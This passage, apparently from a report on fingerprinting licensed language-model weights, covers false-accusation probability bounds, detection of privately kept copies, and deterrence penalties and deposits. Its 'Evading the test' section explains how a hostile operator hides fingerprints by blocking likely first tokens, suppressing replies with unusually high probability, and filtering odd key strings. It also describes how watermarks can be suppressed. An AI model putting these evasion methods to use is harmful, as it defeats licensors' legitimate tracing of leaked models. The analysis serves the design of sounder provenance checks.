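An unrelated model will sometimes give the secret answer by chance. Nasery and colleagues derive a limit on how often this leads to a false accusation. Suppose the licensor tests M fingerprints, chose each answer at random from k candidates, and makes an accusation if more than m answers match. An innocent model can match at most M/k of them on average, and

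Pr[false accusation] ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With 100 fingerprints, three candidates for each, and a threshold of 60 matches, the probability of reaching the threshold by chance is at most about one in 1.5 million. If each fingerprint in a real copy has a 70% chance of still working, the copy fails to reach the threshold only about 2% of the time.

A limit of one in 1.5 million per comparison is not low enough for a large search. If a licensor checks 1,000 online services against the fingerprints of 100 licensees, it makes 100,000 comparisons, and the limit on the chance of at least one false accusation rises to about 7%. Testing 200 fingerprints in each comparison, with a threshold of 120, reduces the limit for the whole search to less than one in ten million and also makes the test less likely to miss a real copy. However, each key may work only once, because the service's operator can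 recognise it afterwards. In that case, a set of 1,024 is enough for five such tests.

A matching fingerprint identifies whose copy leaked, but a hacker or a dishonest employee may have taken it. The licensor, which created the marked copy, could also have leaked it by accident. It could also invent fingerprints afterwards by asking someone else's model a few questions and claiming that the answers were its secret words. Cheng and colleagues propose binding the fingerprints to a cryptographic relation that nobody can alter after delivery. For example, the licensor could give a notary a hash of the fingerprint list before delivering the model.

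### Evading the test

The tests of survival assumed that the operator was not trying to hide anything. In the 2025 study that describes the miqu leak, Nasery and colleagues assumed a hostile operator who has the weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but not the keys. They attacked ten published methods while keeping the model useful to ordinary customers. For eight of the methods, including the one with uncommon but sensible answers, none of the fingerprint questions produced a recognised match. For the other two, 94% and 65% of the questions failed.

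The attacks exploit the fact that a model ranks a memorised secret answer first, so the operator can block the most likely tokens at the start of each reply. A model asked for the capital of France can then no longer begin with "Paris", but it can write "The capital is Paris". Ordinary customers hardly notice, but a test that expects the reply to begin with the secret word fails. The licensor can look for the word anywhere in the reply, but stronger versions of the attack also block similar words and later positions. Models also assign unusually high probability to memorised answers, which lets the operator interfere only with suspicious replies. Other fingerprinting methods use keys made of odd strings of characters, which the operator can filter out.

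These attacks hide the fingerprints without removing them from the weights. If the licensor obtains the file itself, as happened with miqu, it can run the model without the operator's filters, and the fingerprints may still work. The method is therefore much better for tracing a file that someone has posted than for tracing a model behind a service whose operator expects to be tested.

### Copies used in private

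If a licensee keeps the complaint-sorting model for its own use, the licensor has nothing to test. The model runs behind the licensee's firewall and produces only sorted complaints. Cheng's lecture slides *OML*, which share the paper's title, list undetected private use among the system's weaknesses.

A watermark might help if the licensee publishes text that the model has written. It makes some words slightly more likely than others, in a pattern that only the licensor knows, so the licensor can check the text for the pattern without access to the model. But an operator can work out part of the pattern from the model's answers and suppress it, as the 65% attack did. A label such as "billing complaint" is also too short to carry a watermark.

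To learn of a kept copy that is used privately, the licensor depends on people, such as an employee who reports it or a former administrator who mentions it to a new employer.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a kept copy is worth $10 million to the licensee, and there is a 20% chance that the licensee is caught and has to pay. A licensee that cares only about money will delete the copy if the expected penalty is greater than the gain:

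0.2 × penalty > $10 million

so the penalty must exceed $50 million. This total includes any profit that the licensee has to hand over.

| Chance of being caught and paying | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million |
| 20% | $50 million |
| 5% | $200 million |
| 1% | $1 billion |

If a kept copy has a 50% chance of surfacing, the fingerprint works 80% of the time, and the licensor wins and collects in half of those cases, the licensor's overall chance of collecting is 20%. For a copy used only in private, the chance may be closer to 1%. Few companies could pay a billion dollars in damages, and a company with $5 million in assets cannot lose more than that, even if the contract sets a higher amount.

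The law also limits the penalty. US and English courts can refuse to enforce a sum set by a contract if it is far out of proportion to the harm or to the interest it protects. US trade secret law lets a court triple the damages for deliberate theft. A loss of $10 million could then lead to damages of $30 million, which would deter this licensee only if the chance of having to pay were above one in three.

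Other consequences can make up some of the difference. Stealing trade secrets is a crime in the United States, and an administrator may refuse to risk prison for an employer. A licensee caught keeping a copy will probably also lose access to the licensor's next model, which may be worth more than the old one. If a licensee has forgotten a backup, these consequences only give it a reason to search properly.

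Some licensees are beyond the reach of any court the licensor can use. A company may keep all its assets in a country that ignores foreign judgments, and a government agency's property may be immune from seizure. Rival governments have no common court, so they have to rely on inspections. OML proposes that the licensee pay a deposit as collateral and lose it if a test proves a violation. The licensor then does not have to collect anything, though both sides have to trust whoever holds the money and judges the test.

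A large deposit is expensive even for an honest licensee. If borrowing $50 million costs 3% a year more than the deposit earns, the licensee pays $1.5 million a year. The deposit would have to stay in place after the licence ends, because a copy could surface long afterwards. After seven years, it would have cost the licensee more than the $10 million the copy was worth. The licensor could release the deposit in stages as newer models make the old one less valuable.
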